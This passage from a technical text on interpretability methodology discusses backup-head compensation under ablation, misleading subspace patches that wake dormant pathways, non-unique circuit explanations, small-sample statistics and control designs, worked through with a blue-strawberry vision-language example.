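Part of this effect comes from the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its length. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of "blue", and the rest of the state is perpendicular to that direction and has length 8. The whole state then has length 10, so the score for "blue" is 6/10 = 0.60. Without one of the heads, the length is about 8.54 and the score is 3/8.54 = 0.35. The head supplied half the signal for "blue", but removing it lowers the score by only about 42%, even though no other component has changed its behaviour.

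Compensation can be much larger than this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that let GPT-2 small complete sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Removing the three main heads changed the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

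A backup head may do nothing until the main heads fail, so tests on the intact model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head $u$ grows once a set $\mathcal S$ of main heads is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(u\text{ removed, given }\mathcal S\text{ removed})-\mathcal E(u\text{ removed})$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. They scored the resulting ranking by the chance that it places a known backup head above another head. This was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in the damage they caused, the size of the change in output and their depth. Removing these sets instead gave 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

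They also froze the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their values in the intact model, then removed the main heads. This time the margin fell sharply. Freezing blocks only a head's response to the removal, so this test separates heads that respond to it from heads that were contributing all along.

The evidence for compensation in vision-language models is less direct. Lietzow and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when they removed all 21 promoting heads together did not flip when they removed any one head alone. In PaliGemma-3B the share was 35.3%, and removing one particular head flipped 58.7% of the remembered answers. But this pattern can arise without compensation if the effect is spread across many heads. If "red" leads "blue" by 5 points and each of ten heads contributes 1 point, removing any one head leaves "red" in front, while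 removing all ten puts "blue" in front. In the study, removing single heads did lower the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which the flip rate doesn't show.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) comes closer. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B to compare two images better, then restored the original attention patterns of a set of comparison heads.

| Training | Improvement lost, Qwen3-VL-8B | Improvement lost, InternVL3.5-8B |
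|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the comparison heads | 75% | 37% |
| Unrestricted | 13–17% | 2–5% |

In the first row, none of five random sets of heads accounted for more than 14% of the improvement in Qwen or 0.4% in InternVL. The researchers conclude that unrestricted training also opened other routes, which compensate when the comparison heads are reset. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from restoring attention at every position, while the standard procedure restored it only at the positions of the second image. The other routes may instead have been working in parallel from the start. Freezing them during the reset, as Gong and colleagues did, would show whether they respond to the reset.

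### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction promises a more specific result than patching a whole state, but it can create an effect the network doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden numbers. Let the input $v$ be $+1$ for a blue strawberry and $-1$ for a yellow one. The hidden state is $(v,0,v)$, and the output is

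$$o=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=v$$

Only the third number carries the colour to the output. The first varies with the colour but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero on natural inputs, so it is dormant.

Now patch from yellow into blue along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third number alone. The recipient's state is $(1,0,1)$ and the donor's is $(-1,0,-1)$. Their difference along the chosen direction is $(-1,-1,0)$, so the patched state is $(0,-1,1)$ and

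$$o=2\cdot(-1)+1=-1$$

The answer changes to "yellow" even though the number that carries the colour is still set to "blue". This happens because the disconnected number differed between the runs, and the patch wrote that difference into the dormant number.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, whereas patching the MLP's entire activation increased it by 8%. To check the direction, they removed the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and the effect fell to 13.5%. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. A direction trained on the hidden state itself passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

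Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. They apply it to $(0,0,1)$, the direction that carries the signal in the three-number network. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching the full direction gives 5, but patching only the part that affects the output gives 1.8.

That calculation depends on the length of the remaining part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than the original direction, but Makelov and colleagues define their patch for directions of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the part gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes, but so does the misleading one. The output reads only one direction in this network, so removing the components that don't affect it leaves both candidates pointing in that direction. The toy example therefore can't show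 whether the check works. In a real MLP, the output matrix reads hundreds of directions, so the check can fail there, as it did in layer 8.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the real effect. Patching the layer 8 direction produced the intended name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a component can matter without deciding the answer alone. The patch moved the model's average logit difference of about 3.5 by roughly 1.6, so three such components together would change the answer.

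Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about the factual recall experiments, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just encode "return the donor's answer". They recommend training each direction on many examples and testing it on others. They would also call a confirmed dormant pathway a discovery about the network rather than an "illusion". The name matters little for a hypothesis about integration, because a pathway that is active only during a patch can't explain how the model normally answers "blue".

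Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the problem, by comparing the trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the score, then to a first approximation

$$\text{whole state: } w\cdot\Delta,\qquad \text{direction } d:\ (w\cdot d)(\Delta\cdot d)$$

With $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, intervening on the whole state has an effect of 1, but intervening only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207. With $w=(0,1)$, intervening on the whole state has no effect, but intervening along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Training that rewards larger effects will find such directions.

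Tanyel and Ayvaz tested trained directions inside six small language models. At 4,630 places, patching the whole state had no clear positive effect on the answer, yet a trained direction moved the answer at 4,300 of them (93%), usually only slightly. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state, its effect ended up close to that target. They therefore recommend attributing any effect beyond that of the whole-state patch to the training objective.

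The comparison alone doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% against 123.6%. A whole state could also have no effect because it contains two real signals that cancel, although Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

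Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer of their toy network would make the misleading direction the faithful one. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula $x-x+x$, which copies its input in two different ways. So more than one description of the mechanism fits even this toy network.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined how often more than one explanation fits the same network. It used networks that computed Boolean functions such as AND and OR and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the search started from candidate algorithms instead, several passed intervention tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces. Nobody can list all the candidates in a vision-language model, so the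 number of competing explanations is unknown, but a larger network has more room for them.

The problem becomes extreme if the experimenter can use any function to read variables from hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such functions can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. One condition is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Each state then identifies its input, so a flexible enough function can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself and select a replacement state that produces the desired answer. In the paper's experiments, such functions gave nearly perfect scores even in networks with random weights.

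The learned functions also worked on new test data, so the held-out examples that Wu and colleagues recommend would not have exposed them. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would expose them. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the search rather than from anything the model learned in training.

The causal mask gives some protection against misleading results in vision-language models. When the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image positions don't depend on the question, so even an unrestricted function couldn't recover the colour of "the fruit asked about" from them. Such a function could still recover it from the state at the last position, which depends on the whole input.

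The usual restriction is to allow only linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, but it assumes that the model stores its causal variables linearly. It also does not rule out the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, which needs only a single linear direction.

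Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for narrow claims than for claims about a complete mechanism. For example, the claim that layers after layer 20 still read the colour from the image positions would be true under many circuits, and we can test it by swapping image states without knowing which circuit the model uses.

### Small samples, many tests and selected questions

Experimenters often report that an intervention changed no answers in a small sample. If the true rate of change is $p$, the probability of seeing no change in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%. For 50 examples,

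$$(1-p)^{50}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.071$$

so 0 flips in 50 still allows a true rate of about 7%.

| Examples with no flips | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 17 | 19.5% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Small samples also hide differences. Lietzow and colleagues had 21 examples for LLaVA-NeXT on the pictures that defy common sense. Removing the promoting heads flipped 8 remembered answers and 3 visual ones. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the examples where one answer flipped and the other didn't. With 11 such examples, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur 22.7% of the time if both kinds of answer were equally likely to flip. The result is too weak to establish a difference in this model, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

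These calculations also assume that the examples are independent. If a dataset contains each pair of inputs in both directions, the two directions are closely related, and treating them as separate examples makes the interval too narrow. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore keep each pair together with its mirror when they resample the data.

Testing every attention head can produce many false positives. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 heads, so a 5% significance test would flag about 51 of them even if none mattered. Selecting the heads with the largest effects and reporting those effects on the same examples also exaggerates them, because they are partly due to chance. The remedy is to choose heads on one set of examples and measure their effects on another.

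Lietzow and colleagues selected heads whose scores lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, about 4.6% of values lie that far out, regardless of what the heads do. The threshold therefore largely explains their finding that only 2.5–4.8% of heads mediate the conflict, which makes the finding weak evidence that the mechanism is sparse. The selected heads do not seem to be noise, however, because repeating the selection on the second dataset recovered 66 of the 74 promoting heads across the five models, far more than expected by chance.

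Most studies also keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, which makes any disturbance look more damaging. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right, and a disturbance reverses 10% of its answers at random. Six right answers become wrong and four wrong ones become right, so overall accuracy falls by 2 points, but accuracy on the 60 selected questions falls by 10 points. Reporting the effect on the discarded questions, or applying a random disturbance of the same size to the selected ones, reveals this bias. Selection also complicates comparisons between models. Lietzow and colleagues analysed almost three times as many objects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as in the 3-billion-parameter version, so some of the differences between the two models may come from the different sets of objects.

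### Tests for the blue strawberry

A control is useful only if it could have produced the same result as the real intervention. Random directions are often too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so intervening along it barely affects the directions the model uses. A stricter control repeats the whole search with shuffled colour labels and tests the resulting direction.

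Jiang and colleagues found that removing random heads also caused a sharp drop in performance once more than a quarter of the heads were gone, so a random control set must at least contain the same number of components as the set being tested. Matching the sets by the damage they cause, as Gong and colleagues did, is a better control, because removing an equal number of unimportant heads may hardly disturb the model.

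Inserting a state from an unrelated donor shows whether any foreign state would have changed the answer. A text-only task, such as "The strawberry is blue. What colour is it?", shows whether the model can still name colours when it doesn't need the picture. Each row of the table compares a hypothesis about the strawberry with one rival hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Rival | Intervention | Outcome if the hypothesis is right | Outcome if the rival is right | Control |
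|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers read the colour from the image positions | They read it from the question's words | Exchange the image states at a middle layer with those of a yellow strawberry | "Yellow" | "Blue" | Unrelated donor: a picture of another blue object should leave the answer "blue" |
| The model combines the colour with the question | It adds separate contributions from the two | With a grey cup beside a blue or grey strawberry, exchange the early image states, all later positions, both or neither | The blue strawberry raises "blue" only when the question is about the strawberry | It raises "blue" equally for both questions | Unrelated donor: pictures that differ only in the background should not change the score |
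| The last position holds which fruit to look for | It already holds the colour | Patch it from a question about a green lemon into a question about a blue strawberry beside a yellow lemon | "Yellow" | "Green" | Matched-size perturbation: a random change of the same length should favour neither colour |
| A trained direction carries the colour | It wakes a dormant pathway | Patch the direction, then the whole state at the same place, from a yellow strawberry | Both move the answer towards "yellow" | Only the direction does | Random direction, and a direction trained on shuffled colour labels |
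| A set of heads brings in the colour from the picture | The model needs these heads for any answer | Replace their outputs with averages | Questions about the picture fail, but text-only questions survive | Both fail | Text-only task, and random heads matched for damage |
| The model doesn't use a head | Other heads make up for its loss | Remove it while freezing later heads at their normal outputs | The score for "blue" stays the same | The score falls further than without freezing | Matched-size perturbation: remove another head with an output of similar size under the same freeze |
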